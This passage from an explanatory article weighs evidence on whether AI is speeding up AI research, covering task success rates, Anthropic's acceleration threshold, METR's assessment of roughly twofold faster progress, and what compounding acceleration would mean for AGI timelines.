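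Naam's best evidence comes from tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to its models. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July than over the first seven months of the year. On METR's programming tasks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. *AI 2027* had forecast roughly 11 hours by July 2026, which is 44 times what OpenAI measured on its own research, although Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ.

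An 86% success rate is too low for long autonomous projects. If a project needs ten such tasks to succeed in a row and nobody corrects failures, it succeeds only 22% of the time. But the same rate can be very useful to a researcher who steps in when a task fails, since most tasks then take almost none of the researcher's time. These figures are therefore better evidence against full automation in 2026 than against a substantial speed-up.

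Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* sets out Naam's other arguments along with later contributions. Naam expects each gain in capability to bring a smaller increase in speed, and each further step to need far more money and computation. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it required more research spending than the last. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from adding unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. The comparison holds for the parts of AI research that a computer can score quickly, but it is much less convincing for deciding which results matter.

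Naam also argued that overall progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. Two months later, METR published evidence that it had sped up, at least at one company.

### Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is, or seems about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic's published estimates of the acceleration rose from at least 1.5× in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September to about 1.7× in that for the later Haiku 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its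 stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. This is higher than the 1.7 times in the Haiku documentation because METR included unreleased models.

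Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

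The measured acceleration depends on the models and methods used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1× and 2.9×, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4×. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period.

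Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

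In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The bottleneck formula helps to explain how this could fit with a total speed-up of 1.9. If k were 12, about 48% of the work would still be going at the old pace. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, so the true k may be much lower and the slow share smaller. In either case, employees' estimates of their own speed are a poor guide to the company's speed.

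METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She also calculated, by naive extrapolation, that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

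That condition affects the date of AGI more than the measured speed does. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the rate of progress. In the one-point example, if each point leads to another half point, the original point grows to two in total. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the old pace. It would arrive in five years if progress stayed twice as fast, but in a little over two if the speed started at twice the old rate and doubled every year. METR's data cover about one year of faster progress at a single company, which is too little to tell these two cases apart.
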